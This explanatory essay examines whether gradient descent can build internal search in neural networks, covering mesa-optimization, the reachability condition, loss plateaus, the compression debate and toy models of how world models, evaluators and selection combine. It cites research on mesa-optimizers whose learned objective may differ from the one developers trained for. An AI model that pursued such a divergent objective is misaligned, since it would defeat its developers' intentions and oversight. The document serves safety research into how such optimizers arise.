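# Whether a neural network can build internal search step by step from useful partial heuristics

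## What internal search is and what reaching it by training means

An artificial neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose results depend on adjustable numbers called parameters. Small experimental networks have thousands of parameters, and large language models have billions. A training procedure starts them at random values and adjusts them over many rounds until the network does well at some task. The people who ran the procedure usually cannot say what method the finished network uses. Often the method seems to be a large stock of learned rules of thumb. But some networks appear to have learned to search, meaning that they form several possible plans or answers, score them, and act on one that scores well, roughly as a chess program does.

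Gradient descent, the standard training method, makes small changes that each reduce error, so it is unclear how it could produce internal search. It can build a search only if crude, partial versions already help, or if training can somehow get past the stages where they don't. The question also matters in practice. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) pointed out that a network that searches has its own objective, which may differ from the one its developers trained it on.

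### How gradient descent changes a network

Training begins with a loss, a single number L(θ) that measures how wrong the network's outputs are when its parameters have the values θ. For each parameter, calculus gives the slope of the loss: how much L would rise or fall if that one number moved slightly and the rest stayed put. The list of all these slopes is the gradient, ∇L. One step of gradient descent moves every parameter a short way against its slope:

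θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

Here η, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. In practice, computers estimate the gradient from a small random batch of examples, so the path is somewhat noisy. This variant is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Reinforcement learning, in which a network acts in an environment and receives rewards, uses the same scheme to increase reward instead of reducing error.

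With an exact gradient and a short enough step, gradient descent lowers the loss, or leaves it unchanged where the slope is zero. The slope depends only on the current parameters, so a much better network far away in parameter space has no influence on the next step. Gradient descent therefore doesn't build components in anticipation of later use. If a component doesn't affect the current outputs, and still wouldn't after a slight adjustment, its slope is zero and training leaves it alone, apart from noise and the side effects of changes elsewhere.

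### Thermostats, stored moves and A*

A system can produce good results without searching. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees by comparing a reading with a setting and switching the heating on or off, without comparing possible courses of action. A table of stored chess moves may hold the best reply to every position it covers, but looking up a reply doesn't involve comparing moves, because whoever compiled the table already did that. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which holds water in very reliably even though its designer did all the optimizing.

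A*, a standard path-finding algorithm, does search. Given a map, a start and a goal, it keeps a list of the places it has reached so far and gives each place n a score

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the cost of travelling from the start to n and h(n) is an estimate of the cost that remains, for instance the straight-line distance. In each round A* takes the place with the lowest f off the list and adds that place's neighbours. It stops when the place it takes off is the goal. Provided h never overestimates, the route it returns is the cheapest one.

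The algorithm has three parts. The world model predicts what would follow from an action. In A* this is the map, which shows the places reachable from each place and the length of each leg. The evaluator, here f, scores predicted outcomes. The selection mechanism lets the best-scored candidate determine the output. A* always continues from the place with the lowest score and finally returns the route that reached the destination. A system can have a world model without searching. In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski gives the example of a guided missile, which may track its target with a simple model but still steer by a fixed formula. *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* draws a similar line between Google Maps' pathfinder, which works over a model, and a thermostat, which acts on the world directly.

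The alternative to search is a heuristic, a learned rule that maps features of a situation to an action or answer without comparing candidates. (This is different from the "heuristic" in textbooks on A*, which is the estimate h.) A network may contain thousands of these rules, and when the sum of their contributions determines the answer, researchers call them a bag of heuristics. The behavior of a large enough bag can look a lot like search, which is much of what makes the subject difficult.

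### Competing definitions

The narrowest usage of "search" comes from Demski's distinction between selection and control. *Selection vs Control* describes a selection process as one that can produce any element of a space of options and gets feedback on each one it tries, with only the final output mattering. A controller, such as a guided missile, gets one path through the world, and every choice along the way counts. In this narrow sense, a process searches if it evaluates a number of candidates before returning the best, and it is more search-like the more candidates it evaluates. A chess program acts as a controller when it plays a game move by move, and it uses selection to choose each move.

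A much broader definition ignores internal workings and counts anything as general-purpose search if it accepts a goal from a wide class and returns a plan for it. The argument for such a broad definition is that efficient planners seldom list complete options. NicholasKees and janus (2022) observe in *Searching for Search* that almost any plan for a long trip involves booking a flight and getting to the airport, whatever the destination, so a planner can settle those constraints first. Similarly, a chess player may search over threats rather than moves, and each threat rules out a whole class of moves.

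Hubinger and colleagues (2019) define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, policies, plans or the like for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". When training produces a network that is itself an optimizer, they call the network a mesa-optimizer, from the Greek for "below", and the training process the base optimizer. Researchers disagree about how broadly the term applies. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) applies it to networks that seem to fit a small linear model to a sequence by gradient steps while reading it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) argue that this kind of regression is not agentic behaviour. They do count as an agentic mesa-optimizer a network they reverse-engineered that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing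 boxes onto targets.

The definition of internal search determines what an experimenter has to look for. *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019) uses openly behaviourist criteria, testing whether the agent generalises, learns from little data, and does better with extra thinking time. Its Sokoban agent did all three, but this did not establish how it worked internally. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) apply a stricter definition to an agent of the same design. It must form plans and evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and the plans must influence what it does. These requirements correspond fairly well to the parts of A*, and checking them takes measurements inside the network. To test the goal-in, plan-out definition, an experimenter would give the network goals that it never met in training. An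 agent could easily pass the behavioural test and fail the others. The internal definitions are the useful ones for studying gradual assembly because they identify the parts that would have to come together.

### The reachability condition

Even if some setting of a network's parameters would make it search well, training may never find it, because training moves locally and can miss a good algorithm surrounded by bad ones. Hubinger and colleagues call the difficulty of getting to a given algorithm its reachability. They argue that training can produce a mesa-optimizer only if there is a path to it along which performance is "approximately monotonically increasing". They expect how much performance can dip along the way to be critical, because optimization algorithms are complex enough that training might need "a significant portion of the algorithm to be present before performance gains"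 begin. Their argument was theoretical, with no experiment to support it, and they thought it would be hard to tell whether any given network was a mesa-optimizer. Reachability is also separate from incentive, which is whether search would outperform stored heuristics once training had built it.

That passage suggests two rival claims. The first, gradual assembly, is that each addition to a crude search lowers the error a little, so training keeps it. The second, the coordinated jump, is that predictions don't lower the loss until something scores them, and scores don't lower it until they affect the output, so several parts must be in place together before the loss falls. Under the second claim, the parameters could still change gradually, but the intermediate stages would not lower the loss. How serious an obstacle this is depends on the shape of the loss landscape between those stages.

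### Barriers and plateaus

A barrier is a stretch of parameter space where error must rise before it can fall further. Downhill steps can't cross it, so training gets over only through noise or an oversized step. A plateau is a stretch where error falls very slowly because the useful gradient is close to zero. Some slope usually remains, so training can cross it given enough time.

Researchers usually measure barriers between two finished networks, A and B, of about equal loss. The formula in *BUMP* (2026) takes the worst loss on the straight line between them and subtracts their average:

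max over λ from 0 to 1 of L((1−λ)θ_A + λθ_B), minus ½(L(θ_A) + L(θ_B))

A high barrier value rules out only the straight path between two networks. Reordering one network's neurons, which does not change what it computes, can reduce the barrier to zero. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022) accordingly defines connection relative to a particular path, which may be curved. A barrier on one path does not prove that every path has one, and checking them all would be hard in a space with millions of dimensions.

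Plateaus are easier to study, and a toy case shows how they arise when parts depend on each other. Suppose a network has two parameters and outputs a·b·x, where the right answer is x. With x suitably scaled, the loss is ½(1 − ab)², and its slope with respect to a is −b(1 − ab). If both parameters are zero, both slopes are zero, because changing one parameter alone doesn't change the output. If both start at a small value ε, each grows at a rate proportional to the other, slowly at first and then quickly, and training takes roughly log(1/ε) units of time. With three factors, a·b·c, it takes roughly 1/ε. The loss never rises in either case, but for ε = 0.0001 training takes about 9 units of time with two factors and about 10,000 with three.

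Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, proved the same pattern for deep networks. If the first r layers start at the small scale ε, the first plateau lasts for a time proportional to log(1/ε) when r is 2, and to 1/ε^(r−2) when r is 3 or more. This is only an analogy, because layers are not the parts of a search, but it shows that mutual dependence can produce steeply growing delays without a barrier. Rawal and DeWeese also note that whatever has not emerged when training stops is absent from the final model. A long enough plateau therefore has the same effect as a barrier. Long plateaus and sharp drops in the loss can keep alternating later in training, though according to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), nobody has yet established this for the whole training of deeper networks.

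Sparse parity is a harsher case. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) gave networks n random bits, each +1 or −1, and trained them to output the product of k of the bits without being told which k. A guess that identifies all but one of the relevant bits gets no partial credit, because it has zero correlation with the answer, just like a guess that identifies none. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible triples.

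Networks learned the task anyway. For n up to 30 and k up to 4, all 15 main network configurations reached perfect accuracy in at least a fifth of runs at some learning rate, usually after error stayed flat for a long time and then dropped suddenly. If the networks had been searching at random, some runs would have succeeded early by chance, but Barak and colleagues saw none in a million trials. Their explanation is that a network with random parameters depends weakly on all the bits at once, and the gradient differs slightly between the relevant bits and the rest. Training amplifies that difference while loss and accuracy stay flat. Training time grows roughly as n to a power proportional to k.

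In *SGD learning on neural networks*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) measure how much a network must learn at once, which they call the leap. The target x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 3 because the network has to find all three inputs together. The target x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 1 because x₁ helps by itself, x₂ helps once the network has found x₁, and x₃ helps once it has found both. They conjecture that training time grows, up to logarithmic factors, as d^max(leap, 2) for d inputs, and they prove a version of this for some functions and two-layer networks. With d = 100, that is on the order of a million for the first target and ten thousand for the second. Gradual assembly is the claim that search resembles the second target. If it resembles the first, training may still find it, but training time rises steeply with the number of parts that must be learned together.

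A sudden drop in loss can follow gradual learning, so it doesn't show whether a network built an ability step by step or all at once. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained a one-layer transformer, a small relative of today's language models, to add neighbouring numbers in a sequence. While the loss was flat, the network already got the first output right, which takes only copying. Its attention, which determines which inputs feed into which outputs, was also moving gradually towards the correct pattern. When they fixed the attention at its final values from the start, the plateau disappeared. Doing the same with the network's other main component, its feed-forward layer, made little difference. The loss curve looked like a jump, but the plateau before it came from attention learning slowly.

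### Probes, interventions and checkpoints

Experimenters have to look inside the network to see that kind of hidden progress. They can train a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a concept from the network's internal activity. Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square of a Sokoban board, which way the agent would next push a box off it. As a control, they also trained probes on the raw board, because if those did equally well, the first probes would have revealed nothing about the network. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. NicholasKees and janus mention a chess probe for king safety that may have responded to the number of pieces on the board instead. A failed probe shows even less, because the network may hold its candidates in a format that the probe cannot read.

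An intervention is a deliberate change to internal activity, made to see whether behaviour changes as predicted. Taufeeque and colleagues used interventions to redirect their Sokoban agent's next move. Edits based on probes for the agent's own movement worked 20.7% of the time, while edits to the channels they had found by inspecting the network worked 53.2% of the time. They concluded that the probes had also put weight on activity that was only correlated with the plan.

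To learn how a network developed, an experimenter has to probe and intervene on checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved at different points in training. Applying these methods to the finished network alone doesn't show its history. Comparing checkpoints can show, for example, whether a world model was already lowering the error before any part of the network selected among its predictions.

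Four kinds of research provide evidence on gradual assembly. For networks simple enough to analyse, theory can establish which paths exist and how long a plateau lasts. Controlled training of small networks can show whether a chosen task produces search and in what order the parts appear. Dissecting trained agents shows what a network computes, but seldom how it came to compute it. Studies of large language models cover the systems people worry about most, but researchers have the least control over how those systems were made.

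## Whether training favours search over stored heuristics

Search has to be reachable by training, and it also has to do better than the heuristics the same network could store instead. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues gave two main reasons to think it often would. A network may face too many different tasks to store good rules for each, and training tends to favour compact solutions, which search can provide. Most later dispute has been about compactness.

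### Diverse tasks

Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization in bits. Each bit halves the set of policies (rules for choosing actions) still under consideration, so ten bits cut it to about a thousandth. They argue that any given level of performance takes some minimum number of bits, which can come from training or from search that the network does as it runs. Training can supply them by tuning heuristics, but those heuristics have to work on every task the network may be given. Search only has to find a good action for the current task.

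In tic-tac-toe a few simple rules give perfect play, so search would add nothing. In chess most positions are new, and the best programs of 2019 combined learned heuristics with a hand-written tree search. Hubinger and colleagues thought that a network trained to play chess well without hand-written search would plausibly have to learn something like tree search.

They put the trade-off into a toy model:

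x* = argmax over x of [ (P − f(x))/N + x ]

Here N is the number of tasks, each of which needs a completely different policy. P is the total optimization, in bits, that training applies, and it is roughly proportional to the number of training steps. The variable x is the number of bits that the network itself applies by searching each time it faces a task. Training uses f(x) bits to build a network that can search that well. The remaining P − f(x) bits go into tuning heuristics and have to be divided among all N tasks, whereas the network can apply all x bits to the current task. The expression in brackets is therefore the total number of bits per task, and x* is the value of x that maximizes it. The network's computing power caps x, and f(x) can't exceed P.

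As N grows, the heuristics get fewer bits per task while x stays the same, so search becomes more favourable. This assumes that f(x) depends little on N. Hubinger and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that a search algorithm looks about the same whatever the tasks are, but they also warn that the model relies on "many questionable simplifying assumptions".

One of these assumptions is that training picks the best x. Gradient descent doesn't compare finished designs, which matters if search needs some machinery in place before it works at all. Hubinger and colleagues leave f unspecified, so this requirement and the numbers that follow are illustrative additions to their model. Suppose P = 10,000, N = 150, f(0) = 0, and f(x) = 2,000 + 100x for any x above 0. A network with some search then gets (8,000 − 100x)/150 + x bits per task, or about 53.3 + x/3.

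| Design | x | Bits spent on building search | Heuristic bits per task | Total bits per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 0 | 0 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Bare start-up | just above 0 | 2,000 | 53.3 | 53.3 |
| Break-even | 40 | 6,000 | 26.7 | 66.7 |
| Full search | 80 | 10,000 | 0 | 80 |

Full search is the best design, but shifting a little of a network's effort from heuristics to search makes it perform worse, and it doesn't make up the loss until x reaches 40. A procedure that accepted only improvements would therefore stay at 66.7 bits.

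More diverse tasks make the dip easier to cross. With 1,100 tasks instead of 150, heuristics alone give only 9.1 bits per task, and search breaks even at x = 2. The length of training also matters, because with 150 tasks heuristics are the better design until P reaches 6,000, and full search is better after that. If training always moved towards whatever was best at the time, it would build heuristics first and have to switch to search later. This assumes that the first 2,000 bits of search don't improve performance. If a half-built search already helps, for instance because its world model improves the heuristics, the dip is smaller or absent.

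### The compression argument

According to the compactness argument, a method for working out what to do can be stored in less space than a list of what to do in every situation. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a network trained on a single long maze. Storing the route means storing every turn, which could take up to 10,000 bits for 10,000 two-way junctions. A program that finds a path through any maze is only a few lines long, however big the maze. If training favours short descriptions strongly enough, it might therefore produce a general maze-solver from one maze.

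"Risks from Learned Optimization" suggests that almost any training method will have some preference for simple solutions. A network has a limited number of parameters, developers often add penalties on those parameters, and networks tend to fit simple functions even without a penalty. The paper leaves more doubt about whether this preference would lead realistic training to favour search. A penalty on running time would have the opposite effect, because it would reward working out heuristics during training and storing them. The paper also offers a speculative conjecture that the smallest circuit that solves a problem can never be a mesa-optimizer.

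### The fixed-compute objection

In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, Ivan Vendrov (2022) centred an objection on running time. The usual measure of description length, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that does the job, regardless of how long the program takes to run. By this measure, bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it happens to be in order, may be one of the best ways to sort. The program is tiny, but it takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average to sort ten items.

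Human programmers like short programs because their own time is scarcer than computer time. With gradient descent, by contrast, developers fix the network's size before training, which also fixes the number of calculations per answer. Vendrov's example is 50 serial steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of working memory. Training then adjusts the parameters to give the best approximate answer within those limits. A short program that runs for a long time has no advantage, and any computation used to compare candidates is unavailable for better heuristics. Vendrov concluded that the result might well be "a diffuse bundle of heuristics".

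In the toy model, this objection amounts to a low cap on x. If the network could do only 30 bits of search per task, the best design that included search would reach 63.3 bits, and heuristics alone would still do better, with 66.7.

Vendrov allowed for exceptions. Some tasks, such as mazes that change at random between attempts, have few regularities for heuristics to exploit. Search has little disadvantage there because no shortcut exists, so even a weak preference for simplicity could lead training to favour it. Future training methods might also impose an information bottleneck, as evolution does when a small genome has to specify a whole brain. Hubinger and colleagues had already pointed out that deep learning sets each parameter directly and has no such bottleneck. This difference makes human brains, the standard example of an optimizer produced by another optimizer, a poor guide to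 what gradient descent will do.

The objection also applies only to search in the narrow sense of evaluating many candidates, although the title of Vendrov's post might suggest a broader claim. Vendrov thought training might well produce goal-directed controllers. Vendrov gave AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, as an example of strong play without search, but this was a judgement about how the program probably works and was not based on measurements of its internals.

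### Problem relaxation and recursion

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher who had defended the compression argument, replied that Vendrov was picturing an inefficient search. Efficient planners use shortcuts to rule out most options early, and Wentworth argued that a planner can produce these shortcuts itself by a general method called problem relaxation. The planner drops most of the constraints, solves the easier problem, and uses the answer to guide its search on the full problem.

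A planner can simplify a problem by ignoring some of its constraints. Someone planning a trip to buy groceries might first consider only time, find a free hour, and then choose a shop near wherever they will be. In a maze, ignoring the walls leaves a straight line to the exit. A* uses the length of this line as its estimate h, which never exceeds the length of the real route because walls can only make the route longer. Such shortcuts depend much more on the environment than on the goal. Straight-line distance is a useful guide between almost any two towns on a road map, so a network could reuse it for many goals.

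Wentworth's other reply was that search is recursive. A planner can split a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle into a drive to Sacramento and a drive from there to Seattle, and each part is also a route-finding problem. A procedure that accepts any start and goal can solve every part, so a network has to store it only once.

Vendrov agreed that the existence of general methods like relaxation was a strong argument for expecting something like A* inside trained networks, despite the computing cost. Vendrov thought that recursion favoured search even more, but only in recurrent networks, which apply the same parameters repeatedly. A standard transformer sends its input once through a stack of layers, each with its own parameters, so it would have to relearn a procedure at every depth where it needed it. Today's language models partly avoid this limit by writing out intermediate steps before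 they answer. In *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, Musat (2026) treats this as another form of looping. However, that loop runs through written text, so it provides little evidence about search within a single pass.

Wentworth and Vendrov also meant partly different things by "search". Wentworth used a broad definition, in which search takes a goal and returns a plan, while Vendrov thought that people, who may consider only a few dozen options directly, were "not very search-like". A network that planned by relaxation could confirm Wentworth's prediction without contradicting Vendrov's original claim. Relaxation shows that general search can take little compute to run, but a network would also have to learn the relaxation method, which probably makes search harder to learn in the first place.

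### Whether training prefers short programs

Vendrov still rejected the compression argument itself, at least for current methods. The disagreement was over whether gradient descent is biased towards short programs at all.

Wentworth's case for such a preference was based on how much of the parameter space an algorithm fills. If an algorithm needs only a few of a network's parameters, the others can take any value, so many settings of the network run that algorithm. Suppose that each parameter the algorithm needs must fall within a particular tenth of its range. An algorithm that needs 100 parameters then fills 10^−100 of the parameter space, and one that needs 101 fills a tenth as much. Training starts from a random point, so it is more likely to find the larger region. In a 2022 comment on Vendrov's post, Vladimir Nesov gave a version of this argument in which behaviours with shorter descriptions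 take up more of the space.

Vendrov answered with the example of a network consisting of a single N × N grid of numbers. Some grids behave more simply than others because they discard part of their input, but a randomly chosen grid almost never does, so the bias towards simplicity is negligible. Vendrov also argued that if large models really contained short programs, developers should be able to shrink a model like GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, but in practice they had managed a factor of about 2. Another commenter replied that the region would be very large even if half of the directions in parameter space were free, and that free directions need not correspond to individual parameters that developers could delete.

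Vendrov's own explanation of why networks generalize was weight decay, a common technique that pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. This favours a small norm, a measure of the overall size of the parameters, and Vendrov saw no reason to equate a small norm with a short program. Musat has since proved a close link between the two. Let K(f) be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes a function f. In a looped network whose parameters have a fixed precision, the smallest norm that can compute f, in suitable units, approaches

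K(f) / log₂ K(f)

as K(f) grows. For a program of a million bits, the formula gives about 50,000. The logarithm arises because a network can store information in the choice of which connections are non-zero.

This supports the compression argument, but it describes the best possible network rather than the one that training finds. It also assumes the network can loop for as long as it needs and has unlimited memory, whereas Vendrov's objection was about a limit on computation.

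Experiments by Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, show how far practice can be from the theorem. They started with small recurrent networks that already handled simple artificial languages perfectly, such as strings of balanced parentheses, and trained them further by gradient descent. With either of two standard penalties on parameter size, or with no penalty, the networks moved away from the perfect solutions and did worse on test strings. One possible reason is that a small number can still carry a lot of information in its decimal places, which Musat's fixed precision prevents. Abudy and colleagues also tried a penalty on the number of bits needed to write the network down. Training with this penalty usually preserved the perfect networks or found ones with shorter descriptions that worked almost as well,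 but it required an evolutionary algorithm because gradient descent can't follow the penalty. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (2024) illustrates why. Around a perfect network, the standard penalties form smooth slopes, while the description-length penalty forms a jagged surface.

The volume argument has also gained some support. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) estimated how well a network would classify new images if its parameters were picked at random from all the settings that fit the training images perfectly. They used three small network designs and two sets of images. Gradient descent generally did better than random picking, but its advantage shrank as they increased the training set from 30 images to 600. Volume therefore seems to explain more of the networks' generalization when there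 is more training data. However, they tested only image classifiers and didn't measure whether the networks ran short programs.

Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, analysed an idealized learner that weighs every parameter setting by how well it predicts the data. He proved that the bound on the learner's total error shrinks as the region of settings that implement a good predictor grows, so the volume of that region can play the role of description length. The compression argument also needs short, fast programs to fill large regions. Bushnaq thinks this is probably false for some network designs, and he hasn't been able to prove it for transformers that write out their steps. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) treats it as an open question whether the known bias towards narrower networks extends to short programs in general.

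### Favoured designs that training does not find

Gradient descent may not find a compact algorithm even if the training objective clearly favours it. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) designed an objective that gradient descent can optimise and that rewards short descriptions. They tested it on parity, where a transformer reads a string of 0s and 1s and decides whether the number of 1s is odd or even. To find out whether a good solution existed, they wrote a compact one by hand and converted it into parameters.

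The transformer that started from the handwritten solution had a description of about 870 bits and was right on every test string, including strings longer than those in training. Transformers that started from random parameters also got every training string right, but their descriptions came to about 2.8 million bits. They scored only 60.4% on the longer strings, where guessing would give about 50%. The objective strongly favoured the handwritten solution, but training from random parameters never came close to it.

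The parity result means we can't tell from evidence about which design is best whether gradient descent will build it. Parity isn't a search task, so the result doesn't show that training would miss a search in the same way. In the toy model, whether training builds a search depends on the 2,000 bits of start-up overhead, and therefore on how much the parts of the search help before they work together.

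## What each part of a search is worth without the others

A world model, an evaluator and a selection mechanism each seem useless alone, so perhaps training has to produce all of them together. Hubinger and colleagues raised this kind of difficulty when they suggested that performance might not improve until much of the algorithm was in place. A small calculation that reduces each part to a single number can test the idea, though it is only an illustration, not a published result.

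Suppose a network's heuristics have narrowed a decision to n candidate actions and can't tell which of them is best. The true values of the candidates vary with a standard deviation of σ. The world model predicts what each action would lead to, with a correlation a between prediction and outcome. The evaluator scores the predicted outcomes, with a correlation b between its scores and their true values. The network then takes the candidate with the highest score. Compared with picking at random, it gains on average

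a · b · m(n) · σ

where m(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. This is 0.56 for two draws, 1.03 for four and 1.42 for eight. The formula assumes that all the relationships are linear and Gaussian, and that the errors of the world model and the evaluator are independent.

| World model (a) | Evaluator (b) | Candidates (n) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.006σ |
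| 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.26σ |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 8 | 1.15σ |
| 0.9 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

A search gains nothing if either the world model's predictions or the evaluator's scores are random, however good the other part is. It also gains nothing if the network ignores the scores. The parts therefore depend on each other, but they don't have to be good to help. The crudest search in the table gains about one two-hundredth as much as the best one, and gradient descent can work with a small gain.

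### How long the plateau lasts

The slope of the gain is b·m(n)·σ with respect to a and a·m(n)·σ with respect to b. If training moves a and b up these slopes, each grows at a rate proportional to the other, as in the earlier a·b·x example. With four candidates and σ set to 1, two parts that start at ε both reach 0.5 after ln(0.5/ε)/1.03 units of time, which is 1.6 units for ε = 0.1, 3.8 for ε = 0.01, and 8.3 for ε = 0.0001. The network goes through a plateau, but each tenfold reduction in starting accuracy lengthens it by only about 2.2 units.

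Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli solved equations of this kind for linear networks in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013). The product ab follows an S-shaped curve, and the point where both factors are zero is unstable, so almost any small push away from it grows. They also trained nonlinear networks on the same task and found that these learned in much the same way, but warned that the similarity probably depends on the task.

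The selection mechanism may also start weak. If c is the share of decisions in which the network follows the highest score instead of its heuristics, the gain becomes a·b·c·m(n)·σ. As in the earlier example, a third small factor makes the plateau much longer. If a, b and c all start at 0.01, they take about 95 units of time to reach 0.5, compared with about 9,700 if they start at 0.0001.

The length of the first plateau depends on how many factors start small. In the networks that Rawal and DeWeese analysed, the total number of layers hardly affects it, and if only one layer starts small, how small it is makes no lasting difference. The same is true in the calculation. If the evaluator already has an accuracy of 0.5 and the network always follows the highest score, the world model gets from exactly zero to 0.5 in less than one unit of time.

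Training changes accuracy only by adjusting parameters, and a small adjustment may not improve a world model at all. If learning to predict the environment is like learning sparse parity, where identifying only some of the relevant bits doesn't improve predictions, the plateau could be much longer than the calculation suggests.

### When search has a running cost

The calculation so far leaves out the computation and memory that search uses, which Vendrov argued in *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* could have gone into better heuristics. Suppose the network loses 0.05σ by giving them to search, however good or bad the search is. With four candidates, search then produces a net gain only if 1.03ab is greater than 0.05, so two equally accurate parts must both exceed about 0.22. If both are at 0.1, search adds 0.01σ, for a net loss of 0.04σ. With this loss included, the plateau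 becomes a barrier, because a network that relied on heuristics would have to get worse before it got better.

Whether training gets past this barrier depends on how much control the search has at the start. If the penalty for searching is proportional to c, the net gain is c(1.03ab − 0.05)σ. Suppose a and b start at 0.1 and the search makes every decision. Both accuracies pass 0.22 in less than one unit of time, while c falls by only about 2%, so training keeps the search. If the search starts with 1% of the decisions, training reduces c to zero within a quarter of a unit, before a and b have changed much. The barrier therefore stops a network whose heuristics already make almost all its decisions. With c at zero, the network could still improve its world model and evaluator without raising its error, but the gain from search would not drive those improvements.

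Weight decay can have a similar effect. Ziyin, Li and Meng (2022), in *Exact Solutions of a Deep Linear Network*, proved that with weight decay, a linear network with three or more layers has a local minimum at zero. With two layers, zero is a local minimum only if the penalty is strong enough to make it the best solution overall. This is because weight decay penalizes parameters of size ε by an amount proportional to ε². The benefit of multiplying two small factors is also proportional to ε², so either the benefit or the penalty can be larger. The benefit of multiplying three is proportional to ε³, so the penalty is always larger close enough to zero. They also showed that common starting values can place a deep network in the region where training leads to zero, especially when the relationship between inputs and answers is weak.

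### Parts trained for other purposes

Training can improve the parts of a search for reasons unrelated to search. A network trained to predict what it will observe next has to model its environment, even if it never compares actions. Many reinforcement learning agents have a value output, which estimates how much reward will follow from the current situation. Developers train this output directly because they use its estimates during training to measure whether an action turned out better than expected.

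These uses can get a network past the barrier. If prediction and value training bring the world model and the evaluator to an accuracy of 0.3 each, a four-candidate search has a net gain of about 0.04σ from the start. If the evaluator alone has reached 0.5, the world model needs an accuracy of only about 0.10 for search to have a net gain. Saxe and colleagues found a comparable advantage from pretraining, in which a network first learns the structure of its inputs without labels. In linear networks trained on handwritten digits, pretraining gave the layers starting values from which they learned the main task faster.

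A selection mechanism might also help a network predict people. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) points out that people often optimize, so a network that predicts them may need machinery for reasoning about optimization. The paper suggests that the network could probably reuse this machinery to do its own optimization. It gives no experiment to support this, and a network could predict many human choices from habits and context alone.

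### What competence implies about world models

An agent may acquire a world model even if nobody trains it to predict anything. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent's choices contain a model of its environment if the agent is good enough at goals with several steps. Their environments have a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other. Each goal is a series of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between several such series. The agent must succeed with at least 1 − δ times the highest achievable probability. Anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can then estimate P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state, with an error of at most

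√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this bound is 0.24 when n is 11 and about 0.07 when n is 101. The model becomes more accurate as the agent succeeds more often or handles longer goals.

In the proof, the agent chooses between two bets. Suppose a lever opens a door 30% of the time. To succeed, the agent must pull the lever 100 times and correctly bet whether the door will open at most r times or more than r times. Its first action commits it to one bet. An ideal agent bets on "more than r" when r is low and switches to the other bet when r reaches about 30, so the switching point reveals the probability that the lever opens the door.

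Richens and colleagues tried a version of this method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption, but the recovered model still became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to partly random agents and to environments that the agent can't fully observe. For partly random agents, the proof requires δ to be below one half.

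The result doesn't apply to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent can be optimal even though its choices reveal nothing definite about the transition probabilities. So training on one-step tasks may not give a network any world model to start from.

The theorem still leaves open whether agents with longer goals search. A huge table listing the best action for every goal and history would satisfy it without predicting anything. Richens and colleagues say that they proved the existence of a world model in the policy, "not its specific use (e.g. for planning)". The quantity *a* in the calculation measures predictions that the network computes and passes to an evaluator, whereas the theorem establishes only that an outside observer could work out the probabilities from the agent's behaviour. The theorem also doesn't establish whether the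 agent has an evaluator or a selection mechanism, or which part came first. However, researchers have found plans that influence behaviour inside trained Sokoban agents.

### MuZero with and without search

In some engineered agents, researchers can measure what each part contributes. MuZero, a DeepMind program, learns a world model, a value function and a policy, which supplies its heuristics. Its developers wrote the search procedure by hand, so experimenters can replace it or switch it off. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) did this in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, on eight tasks including Sokoban, Go on a small board, Atari games and simulated robot control.

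One experiment by Hamrick and colleagues shows the harm a poor evaluator can do. They gave trained agents a perfect simulator in place of the learned world model, and a breadth-first search that ignored the policy's preferences. In Sokoban, which has five possible actions, five steps of this search were enough to try each action once, and the agent then took the one with the highest estimated value. It did much worse than when it followed its policy without searching. They suggest that the value estimates were less accurate for actions the policy rarely took. If so, the search would often have picked a bad action whose value the agent had overestimated.

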